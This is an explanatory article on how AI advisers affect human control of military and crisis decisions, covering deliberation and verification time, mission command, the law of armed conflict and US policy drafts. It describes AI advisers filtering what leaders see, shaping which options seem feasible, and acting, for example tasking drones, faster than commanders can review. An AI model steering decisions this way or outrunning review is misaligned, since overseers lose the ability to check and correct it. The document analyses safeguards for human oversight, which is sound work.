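# Deliberation time and human control when leaders are advised by AI

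## What an AI adviser can do while a leader is still deciding

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a decision-maker assessments, options or recommendations, and may also carry out tasks. Military headquarters already use such systems, and researchers have begun to ask what would happen if one were used in a head of government's crisis meetings. These systems search, compare and write much faster than the people they advise can read. Human control of a decision therefore depends on time as well as authority. Someone with the sole right to give an order may still not have time to understand the system's output, check it and choose something else.

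An imaginary briefing shows how much faster an AI adviser can work than the people it advises. A general asks whether a brigade can still reach the coast by Thursday now that a bridge is down, then looks at the map for two seconds. In that time, the AI searches the night's engineering and fuel reports, simulates the march over several other routes, and drafts a message asking a drone unit to photograph the nearest ferry crossing. By the time the general asks about the ferry, four ranked plans are on the screen, and the chief of staff has read only the title of the first.

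Each of those plans is a course of action, the military term for a complete plan offered to a commander for achieving the aim. A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who keeps the authority to decide. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases and messaging, without a person prompting each step. The adviser in the briefing is a decision-support system while it ranks plans and becomes an agent once it can send the message to the drone unit by itself.

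The general's decision window runs from when she learns that a decision is needed until it is too late to decide, which here is when the brigade has to set off. Deliberation time is the part of the window in which she weighs what to do. Verification time is how long she would need to check whether the machine's output is right.

### Two seconds of output

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, though most read at between 175 and 300. They read aloud at an average of 183, and narrators record audiobooks at 140 to 180. Talking faster can help a briefer, but listeners follow recorded speech well only up to about 275 words per minute, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study comparing reading with listening.

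Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *GPT-6 Astra*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists that OpenAI model's standard output at 45 to 49 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that the next version, Fable 5.2, writes up to 30% faster and that customers who pay double can raise the speed by up to two and a half times. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the highest speed, up to 750 tokens per second, for a service running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide now also directs GPT-6 Astra users to an Ultrafast service.

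A million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages, by Artificial Analysis's reckoning. At roughly 500 words a page, one token is about three-quarters of a word. The rest is arithmetic:

| What is running | Tokens in two seconds | Words | Time to read at 238 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | 90 | 68 | 17 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 1,500 | 1,125 | 4 minutes 44 seconds |
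| 100 copies at the standard rate | 9,000 | 6,750 | 28 minutes |
| 100 copies at the Ultrafast rate | 150,000 | 112,500 | 7 hours 53 minutes |

A person speaks five or six words in the same two seconds. The Ultrafast figure is the seller's stated maximum, and the last row holds only if a headquarters could buy a hundred streams of a service that OpenAI first offered only to selected customers. The human reading times are too short, because they are for ordinary prose read once. A movement plan full of grid references and fuel tables takes longer to read, and even longer to check.

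The table also leaves out the wait before a model starts to answer. The strongest models first work through a problem at length, in text the user need not read. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 3 seconds to begin its answer at the lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at the highest, while its score on the company's index of tests rose from 43 to 57. The top model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, takes about 41 minutes on an average test task. So an adviser that starts from nothing and answers within the general's pause gives her a weaker analysis than the same model could produce in a few minutes.

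The wait for an answer may not limit AI advisers for long. GPT-6 Astra's 200-second wait would shrink to about 12 seconds if the model ran at 750 tokens per second and the wait consists entirely of generating text. An adviser can also start before anyone asks. If it has been working on the brigade's march since midnight, it only has to retrieve the answer when the general mentions the bridge.

### Modelling, simulating and acting

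How fast an AI adviser writes matters less than the purpose of the writing. The adviser's work consists of modelling, simulating and acting, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Modelling means building a working picture of the situation, the adversary or the leader. Modelling the situation mostly means reading everything that has come in, and GPT-6 Astra accepts a million tokens in a single request. That is about 80 hours of transcribed speech, or two working weeks of a commander's meetings. An adviser with those transcripts would have a record of which risks she accepted, which options she dismissed and whose objections changed her mind. It might still be unable to predict her next choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its review of AI for operational commanders that data on human behaviour is hard to use well, because much of what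 matters can't be observed directly. An adversary is even harder to model, because adversaries try to deceive.

A model of the situation also determines what the leader sees. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI systems filter information and shape which options look feasible, so that commanders respond to the software's priorities instead of the unfiltered data. They report no measurements to support this. Human staffs have always filtered information too, but a commander can ask a colonel what he left out, and the colonel has read little enough material for another person to reread it.

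Simulating means comparing many plans by playing each one forward. In a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute and scored 97% for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. Richards and Arrington (2026), who recount the trial in *The Machine Staff*, add that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

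How far to trust a simulation depends on what it predicts. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack both accurate models and directly observed data. A thousand runs will narrow the answer to whether the brigade's trucks can cover the longer route on the fuel they carry, because that rests on physical laws. If the question is whether the enemy will shell the ferry, a thousand runs will mostly repeat the programmers' or the model's assumptions about the enemy commander, and the precise-looking percentage they produce may hide this.

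Acting means doing things in the world, such as sending messages, assigning sensors, or moving fuel or aircraft. An AI often acts more slowly than its writing speed suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates ordinary computer programs. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. An agent connected directly to a messaging or tasking system doesn't have to click through programs, so it needs only the time it takes to compose the request. Actions are also harder to ignore than written advice. If the AI sends the message to the drone unit, a crew may have launched before the general has finished reading about the ferry.

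The standard military account of why this speed matters comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer. He described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and argued that the side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Modelling speeds up observing and orienting, simulation prepares the decision, and agents speed up the action. If a person makes the decision, the time it takes still depends on that person, and it becomes a larger share of the cycle as the other steps get shorter.

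Even so, AI saves far less time in a working headquarters than its raw output speed would suggest. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a report that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, where specialists once needed weeks, but that planning teams using them completed mission analysis only 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. These figures need some caution because the item also promotes an e-book from Scale AI, a company that sells such tools, and does not name the organisation that ran the test. If they are roughly right, planners spend most of their time reading, arguing and agreeing, and producing text faster does little to shorten that.

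### The commander's staff and the running estimate

Commanders already depend on others to do most of their reading. According to Richards and Arrington, military staffs exist because no single person can absorb the changing intelligence, the condition of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply position while continually having to make decisions. Each staff section covers one area, such as intelligence or logistics, and turns the information into judgements the commander can use.

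A section does this through its running estimate. US Army doctrine defines this as a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the operations planned next. The estimate contains facts and assumptions, the location and strength of friendly units down to two levels below, the enemy's activities and capabilities, and civilian considerations. It ends with conclusions and recommendations, and gives the risk of each.

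Even with the estimate, commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need to decide, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), a paper by trainers who observe large exercises. Staffs present vehicle counts and supply totals without analysis. The usual templates put conclusions last, where they become an afterthought. Many headquarters update the estimate only once or twice a day, to suit the schedule of meetings. The trainers want staffs to present the conclusion first and keep the supporting data in reserve.

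AI is well suited to revising an estimate whenever a report arrives and putting the recommendation at the top. Richards and Arrington say machines could let staffs shrink by synthesizing intelligence and keeping running estimates current. They cite the Pentagon's Agent Network, which Tucker (2026) also covered in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. More ordinary uses are widespread. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, although that figure doesn't separate officers planning campaigns from clerks editing memos. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the Iran war, technology specialists prototyped dozens of apps alongside operators at US Transportation Command,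 which moves American forces around the world.

However, the Army trainers attached a condition to their advice that staff officers must be able to show their work when asked, so that others can verify the calculation. A commander who doubts the nine can ask the major who added it up. If software did the adding, the major may know only what was in the summary the commander read. Richards and Arrington would keep people in the part of a headquarters that coordinates information and is accountable for it, and they warn that a small staff copes badly when a network link fails or a section chief is lost. But people can answer only for what they have had time to understand, so if a smaller staff uses a faster machine, each page the commander receives could get less checking than before.

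### Senior decision-makers and console operators

A senior decision-maker is someone who can set or change the aim of an operation or policy, and who normally decides on advice from other people. Examples include heads of government, ministers, members of the US National Security Council, and generals or admirals who command through a staff. A console operator has a narrower job. An air-defence operator, for instance, watches one system and decides, perhaps many times in a shift, whether a track on the screen is hostile.

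Operators use the machine directly and learn how it tends to behave. Senior leaders mostly get its output second-hand, in a briefing, and the Army trainers observed that commanders often have little or no involvement on the floor where their staffs run current operations. Leaders also face different kinds of questions. An operator may need to know whether a track is an airliner, a factual question that may be settled within minutes. The decision to answer a blockade with a convoy depends on aims, allies and public opinion, and historians may still disagree about it decades later. A senior leader usually has more freedom to ask for another option or wait a day, which an operator facing a missile can't do. This matters for meaningful human control, which requires that a person understands a decision, can change it and can answer for it.

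People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The general shows it if she sends the brigade down a route the adviser wrongly marked as clear, or if she overlooks a flooded road because the adviser didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. She would show it if she rejected a sound route because software had proposed it. A leader who asks for proof is showing neither. But a leader with no time to check the advice has to rely on a general attitude of trust or distrust towards the machine, and either attitude will sometimes be wrong.

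Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, looked for these tendencies at the level of national leadership. They gave a group of technology and regional experts an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military courses of action and explained the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and then to weigh its answers against those of the other people in the room. They had to gain confidence in the assistant as they would in any other adviser, and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow a crisis decision down. Yet one participant compared having the system in the room to having Henry Kissinger there, and the researchers thought that a group under time pressure might defer to it.

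The workshop participants were experts playing roles, and neither the blockade nor the AI adviser was real. Most of the experimental evidence comes from operators, cadets and members of the public, who are even further from high office and often worked on tasks where the researcher already knew the right answer.

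## What command doctrine, law and philosophy require of the person who decides

Long before software advised them, commanders depended on people who knew more than they did and who acted out of their sight. Military doctrine therefore already has rules for keeping control of a decision that someone else prepares or carries out. Those rules depend on assumptions about the subordinate, some of which an AI adviser meets better than a young captain would and some of which it hardly meets at all. Philosophers and lawyers reached the same problem by asking who is to blame when something goes wrong. Their answers help determine whether a leader who approved a machine's plan in a few seconds really made a decision.

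### Mission command and the commander's intent

Under mission command, the commander states the aim and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act within them. The practice developed in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and the US Army's manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) makes it that army's normal approach to command. It depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. For example, a general might intend her brigade to hold a port by Thursday so that an allied force can land there. If a bridge on the route collapses and the radio fails, a battalion commander who knows that purpose can work out that it is better to get half the brigade to the port on Thursday than all of it on Friday.

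The manual lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and officers mostly acquire them by training and serving together. An AI adviser's competence is easier to establish in one way, because a headquarters can give it a thousand practice problems in an afternoon, but the results hold only for that version of the software and for problems like those tested.

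It is harder to judge whether the general and an AI adviser have a shared understanding. An adviser with transcripts of two weeks of meetings has a fuller record of the general's words than any battalion commander has. But her intent also depends on much that nobody states. Her battalion commander knows without being told that she wouldn't drown a company to save six hours, and a language model will usually infer that too. However, the general has watched the battalion commander make mistakes for two years and has some idea where his judgement fails. She has no such history with a model that its maker replaces every few months.

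An AI agent differs from a subordinate officer in that it can't be held responsible. A commander always remains responsible for what her subordinates do, but a human subordinate is responsible as well. A superior can relieve an officer who exceeds his limits, and a court martial can convict him, but nobody can do either to software. If the general gives an AI agent the freedom that mission command gives an officer, she is the only one of the two who can answer for its choices, including those she never saw. This problem arises when an AI adviser sends orders to a drone unit, but not when it only ranks plans, because mission command governs subordinates who act.

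### Decision points and the one-third rule

Staffs also try to make some decisions early, while there is time. They identify decision points, the places or moments at which they expect the commander to have to choose, and agree beforehand what information will settle each choice. The general's staff might agree that the brigade will take the inland road unless the engineers confirm by noon on Tuesday that the ferry can carry loaded trucks. For this to work, a subordinate must notice the relevant report and pass it up at once, and software may well do that more dependably than a tired watch officer. The commander must also have thought about the criterion when she had time. If the adviser drafted the criterion along with its four plans, and she approved everything together, Tuesday's choice will follow from a criterion she never weighed.

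US Army planners also follow a one-third–two-thirds rule. A headquarters uses no more than a third of the time before an operation starts and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If a division has 36 hours and each headquarters uses its full third, the division takes 12 hours, the brigade takes 8, the battalion takes 5 hours 20 minutes, and the companies get the remaining 10 hours 40 minutes. After *n* headquarters, (2/3)ⁿ of the time is left, or about 30% after three.

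The rule assumes that subordinates need time to read the order, study the ground and rehearse. An AI agent needs little of that time, but the soldiers who carry out the plan still need it, and a fast adviser can give them more. If the division plans in one hour instead of twelve, the brigade starts with 35 hours. But the rule caps a headquarters' share of the time without setting a minimum, so a general who approves a plan after ten seconds has complied with it. This mattered little before because human staffs plan slowly. Proposals for fixed minimum review times would add a lower limit.

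### Command by negation

Under command by negation, a subordinate announces an intention and acts on it without waiting for approval, unless the commander forbids it. The US Navy uses this arrangement in carrier groups because missiles may arrive within minutes and an admiral can't approve each response. Separate officers direct the defence against aircraft, ships and submarines, and they mark messages announcing their intentions UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed".

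The admiral's silence counts as consent, which is reasonable only if she can read all the messages and has enough notice to object. The time between the announcement and the act has to cover the time she takes to see the message, understand it and object, plus the halt time, which runs from a human order to stop until the system has stopped. Officers announce their intentions at roughly a pace that another officer can follow. But if an AI agent announced 300 intentions an hour and the admiral needed 30 seconds for each, she could read at most 120 of them in that hour. At least 180 would go ahead unread, and nobody could tell from her silence which ones she had accepted.

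### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. Its members argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, doesn't meaningfully control the weapon.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner driver steering a car to the right. The instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if the learner had tried anything else. The learner could not have made the car go left, but she steered it and is responsible for the turn. In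 their theory, a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons, meaning that a good enough reason to act differently could have led that process to a different choice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. A system can fail either condition even with a person in the loop.

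Suppose the general approves the top-ranked plan, the ferry crossing, five seconds after it appears. Tracking depends on whether a strong reason against the plan would have changed the outcome. Say several hundred refugees are sleeping in the ferry terminal. If the adviser would have found them in the overnight reports and ranked the plan lower, as she would have wanted, the decision tracks her reasons even though she read almost nothing. If it would have missed them, she would have had to notice the mistake herself in five seconds. She almost certainly wouldn't have, so her approval added no control beyond what the designers and her staff had already built in.

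Tracing depends on what she understands. She may satisfy it even with only five seconds to decide if she has exercised with the adviser for months, knows that it handles civilian movements badly, and told her staff last night to check for them by hand. If the supplier replaced the model last week, she may know too little about it. In that case nobody understands enough to answer for the crossing, because the supplier's engineers understand the model but have never heard of the ferry.

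On this account, a leader can do much of the necessary thinking in advance. That is plausible for a missile-defence crew, who can decide in peacetime what they would shoot at, but less so for a prime minister facing a blockade, because some of the reasons that matter will occur to people only once the crisis has begun.

The account also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, separate a user's immediate intentions from more distant reasons, such as a society's general aims. An AI adviser could therefore follow national policy while ignoring the intentions of the minister using it. The tracing condition is too easy to satisfy if any person in the chain counts, because citizens who want to know who took the country to war won't be satisfied with the name of a capable engineer. Luciano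 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, tightened the condition by requiring that people's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. Senior leaders nearly always have the authority, but approving a recommendation in five seconds puts their ability in doubt.

### Legal duties that take time

In the law of armed conflict, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places most of the duties in an attack on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes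 apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, in its July 2023 revision, also requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

If the general wants to strike the artillery that threatens the ferry, someone has to confirm that the guns are still where the drone detected them, find out who lives nearby, choose a weapon and a time, and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. Software can speed up all of these steps. It helps less with proportionality, because someone still has to judge whether six expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to a safer crossing, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

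The law sets no minimum time for these checks. When they ratified the Protocol, Britain and several other states declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. A frigate crew with forty seconds is therefore required to check less than a planner with the whole night. An AI adviser that can search every report on a village in a minute makes more checking feasible, so a commander who could have used it and didn't has a weaker excuse than commanders who had no such tool. Hurrying only to keep up with a headquarters' own software is also a weak excuse. If events allowed six hours and the commander used ten seconds, she could hardly argue that she had no time to verify the target.

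Heads of government face a separate test before they use force. A state may act in self-defence only if force is necessary, and only in proportion to the attack. The American Secretary of State Daniel Webster gave the classic statement of necessity in 1841, when he wrote to the British about the *Caroline*, a steamer that their forces had destroyed in American waters. He demanded that they show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still dispute how far those words bind states today, especially before an attack has begun. Under Webster's test, the state has to show that it had no time to deliberate. An AI adviser that forecasts an attack and has a strike plan ready seconds later may make delay feel impossible, but having a plan ready doesn't show that there was no time to deliberate.

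Courts that review a commander's judgement compare it with what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information at the time. An American tribunal at Nuremberg reasoned this way in 1948 in the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded from the facts he had that the destruction was necessary. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based its test on a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available".

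An AI adviser makes "available" hard to interpret. Imagine that a report about the refugees had been in the adviser's files for six hours before the general approved the crossing. A prosecutor could argue that she had the information, because one question would have produced it. Her lawyer could answer that no reasonable commander reads a million tokens. The standard could also weaken over time. If most commanders come to approve such plans in seconds, a defendant can argue that reasonable commanders do so. The *Galić* wording offers some protection, since judges could find a widespread practice unreasonable.

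### Directive 3000.09 and the House provision

American policy on machines and force rests mainly on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, American diplomats defended that vagueness, calling "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. They wrote that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon, but does require people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. An AI adviser makes recommendations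 on those same decisions, and the definition provides no way to tell whether a person has judged the recommendations or only approved them.

The directive covers weapons because its drafters wanted to prevent unintended engagements, such as a missile battery firing on a friendly aircraft. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Planning software that proposes 200 targets and waits for a signature falls outside that definition, because a person formally selects every target. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

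Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 draft, would extend the same policy to advice from AI. It would give the Secretary of Defense a year to update the directive and related policies so that they also govern AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The draft names operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendations.

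Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argued that conventional planning has built-in checks because many specialists take part, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general, told the magazine that he favoured oversight but expected officials to find it hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the tools improved.

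Section 1513 would require officials to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence. They would then set requirements for approval, testing, training and audit records, along with "realistic and combat-effective" rules for operators to intervene and override. The section does not address how long a person needs to check a recommendation. The section before it, on deploying AI models quickly, would have officials measure how long they take to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update an AI system. Congress would learn those times, but they do not include how long a headquarters takes to approve what the software produces.

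The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a stricter text. According to Liang, it would require that people be able to supervise and stop these systems, and that the systems give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records will help an investigator afterwards, but they help a commander beforehand only if she has time to read them. The committee would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills, which bears on whether officers will still be able to check a plan they didn't make.

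The full House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Members could offer 320 amendments on the floor, so the wording of Section 1513 may have changed since May. A Senate vote to open the way to debate failed on 14 July. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate text that only the committee had passed. At that date the provision was still a proposal and not legally binding. Since the 1977 fiscal year, these acts have become law on average 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October.

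The directive may change regardless of what Congress does, because a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June orders the Pentagon to rewrite it. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When a supplier accepts that term, limits on how commanders use its model depend more on the legal duties of verification and precaution.

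### Commitments by other states and at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The talks run by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a binding agreement. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted in December 2024 for further consultations, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

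National positions differ mostly in how much human involvement they demand. In 2022, Britain opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. China proposed a ban the same year, but only on weapons that combine several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. The Chinese ban would therefore not cover a weapon that someone could stop, even if they had very little time to do so.

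All of these positions concern weapons. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which more than fifty states have endorsed, also covers decision-support systems for defence leaders at every level. These states agree to train people well enough to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it has no provision on time for review.

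Governments have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. American officials put similar words into the first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, but dropped them from the version that other states endorsed that November. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has joined neither their statement nor the 2022 pledge.

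Because the 2022 pledge includes the word "informing", it requires human control of an adviser's work as well as the decision, for example when the adviser judges a missile warning to be genuine and ranks a president's possible replies. The Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision. The Senate committee's bill likewise addresses the decision, and would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. A president who approved an AI's first-ranked reply within seconds could probably comply with both the statement and the bill.

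## Theory: how a faster adviser can take over a decision

A president who approves an AI's top-ranked reply within seconds has had almost no time to check or weigh it. The AI may also have shaped his choice before he saw the options, by leaving some out, choosing the wording or starting preparations.

### The time budget

Suppose a leader has a decision window of *W* minutes. Her staff or software takes *g* minutes to generate plans and shows her *k* of them. She needs *v* minutes to check each one, so her verification time is *kv*, and her deliberation time is the *d* minutes she spends weighing the plans against each other. She can make an informed choice only if

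*g + kv + d ≤ W*

In an invented example, a general's brigade must set off in 26 minutes. Her staff spends 16 minutes drawing up three plans, then she spends two minutes checking each plan and four minutes weighing them, which uses all the available time. An AI adviser that plans 100 times faster than her staff would take about ten seconds, cutting the total to about 10.2 minutes.

| Who plans, and what the general does | Planning | Checking | Weighing | Total minutes |
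|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff, three plans | 16 | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| AI 100 times faster, three plans | 0.16 | 6 | 4 | 10.16 |
| AI 1,000 times faster, three plans | 0.016 | 6 | 4 | 10.016 |
| AI 100 times faster, ten plans | 0.16 | 20 | 4 | 24.16 |
| AI 100 times faster, three plans, no checking | 0.16 | 0 | 4 | 4.16 |

Making the AI another ten times faster saves less than nine seconds. Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can't bring the total below the time the other parts take. Here the other parts are ten minutes of human thought, so any large further saving has to come from less time spent checking or weighing the plans. The AI can also cancel out the time it saves if it offers more plans. With ten plans, the decision takes the general almost as long as it did originally, even if weighing ten takes no longer than weighing three.

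Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of the whole economy around the same imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. They conclude that a firm can come to gain from using unverified output, because it keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. A headquarters could face a similar temptation, because an officer who approves plans without checking them gets credit for speed while the soldiers on the ferry bear the risk. However, the model is economic theory, and they took no measurements in any headquarters.

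Checking can get faster too. If three majors check one plan each, checking takes two minutes instead of six, but the general then has to take their word for it. A second AI could check the first, although Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. Some claims are much easier to check than to produce. An AI may search thousands of routes to find one that avoids a broken bridge, and a captain with a map can confirm in seconds that it does. The captain has no similarly quick way to check a forecast that the enemy won't shell the ferry.

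The formula also leaves out the thinking a leader does while she waits. During the 16 minutes her staff spent planning, the general could study the map, call an engineer and remember how the last river crossing went. An adviser that answers in ten seconds removes that time too, and people will probably not notice the loss because it was never scheduled as deliberation.

### Inherent and induced time scarcity

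*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why leaders run short of time. Inherent time scarcity comes from events. For example, a nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and no change at headquarters will slow it down. Induced time scarcity arises when an organisation makes people keep pace with its machines. In terms of the budget, the organisation either sets a deadline shorter than *W* or raises the number of plans without adding people to check them.

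Their example of induced scarcity is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza, which the magazines +972 and Local Call reported in 2023 and 2024. An anonymous source told the magazines that there was no time to look deeply into a target and that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they generated. If that account is right, the superiors set the pace of the reviews.

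One way to tell inherent from induced scarcity is to ask what would happen if the headquarters took an hour longer. The scarcity is inherent if the tide would turn and strand the ferry, and induced if the only consequence would be a worse average planning time. In the example, the general would have 26 minutes because of the tide, but a division commander who demanded an answer in ten because the software can manage it would cut that by 16.

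A rival's speed makes the distinction harder to draw. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build more powerful AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Suppose the enemy also has an AI adviser and can now fire artillery at the ferry in ten minutes, when it used to need an hour. The general has only ten minutes, and she can't recover the lost time by reforming her own staff. But the two armies have induced the shortage together, and both could have more time if both slowed down.

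Competition can also shorten decisions that have no such deadline. Annett and Giordano argue that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for evaluation and debate. Officers who have learned to fear a faster enemy may rush the choice of next year's supply base, even though they have time to deliberate.

### Can AI buy time in a nuclear warning?

American commanders expect AI to give leaders more time. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said it could provide more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In a November 2024 talk reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that if a president asked how to carry out a particular aim, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes instead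 of a couple of hours.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposal makes a similar case for early warning, the network of satellites and radars that detects a missile launch. It suggests that AI could process the network's signals in bulk, leaving decision-makers more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that if AI did extend decision time, it could greatly reduce the risk that a crisis escalates by mistake.

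Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would save any time in early warning, because someone has to check its output. Even a system that was right in nearly all tests could be wrong about the launch it has just reported. Researchers have found images that fool AI systems but would never fool a person, and a warning system might fail in the same way. Its reasoning is also hard to follow, so an officer may wait a long time for a useful explanation of an alarm. One false alarm could start a nuclear war, so officers would have to question every alarm, and that could use up all the time the AI had saved.

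An AI gives a leader more time to decide only if it shortens processing by more than it lengthens checking. Suppose a missile will land in 25 minutes. The existing system takes four minutes to report it and officers take five to check the report, which leaves the president 16 minutes. If an AI reports the launch in one minute and the check still takes five, he has 19. If the check takes eight, he is back to 16, and if it takes eleven, he has 13.

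Nobody has published the real checking times, and Amoroso and colleagues claim only that checking may cancel the gain. Their argument is weaker than it first looks because officers already check conventional warnings, for instance by comparing satellite data with radar. Only the extra time needed to check an AI should be subtracted from the gain.

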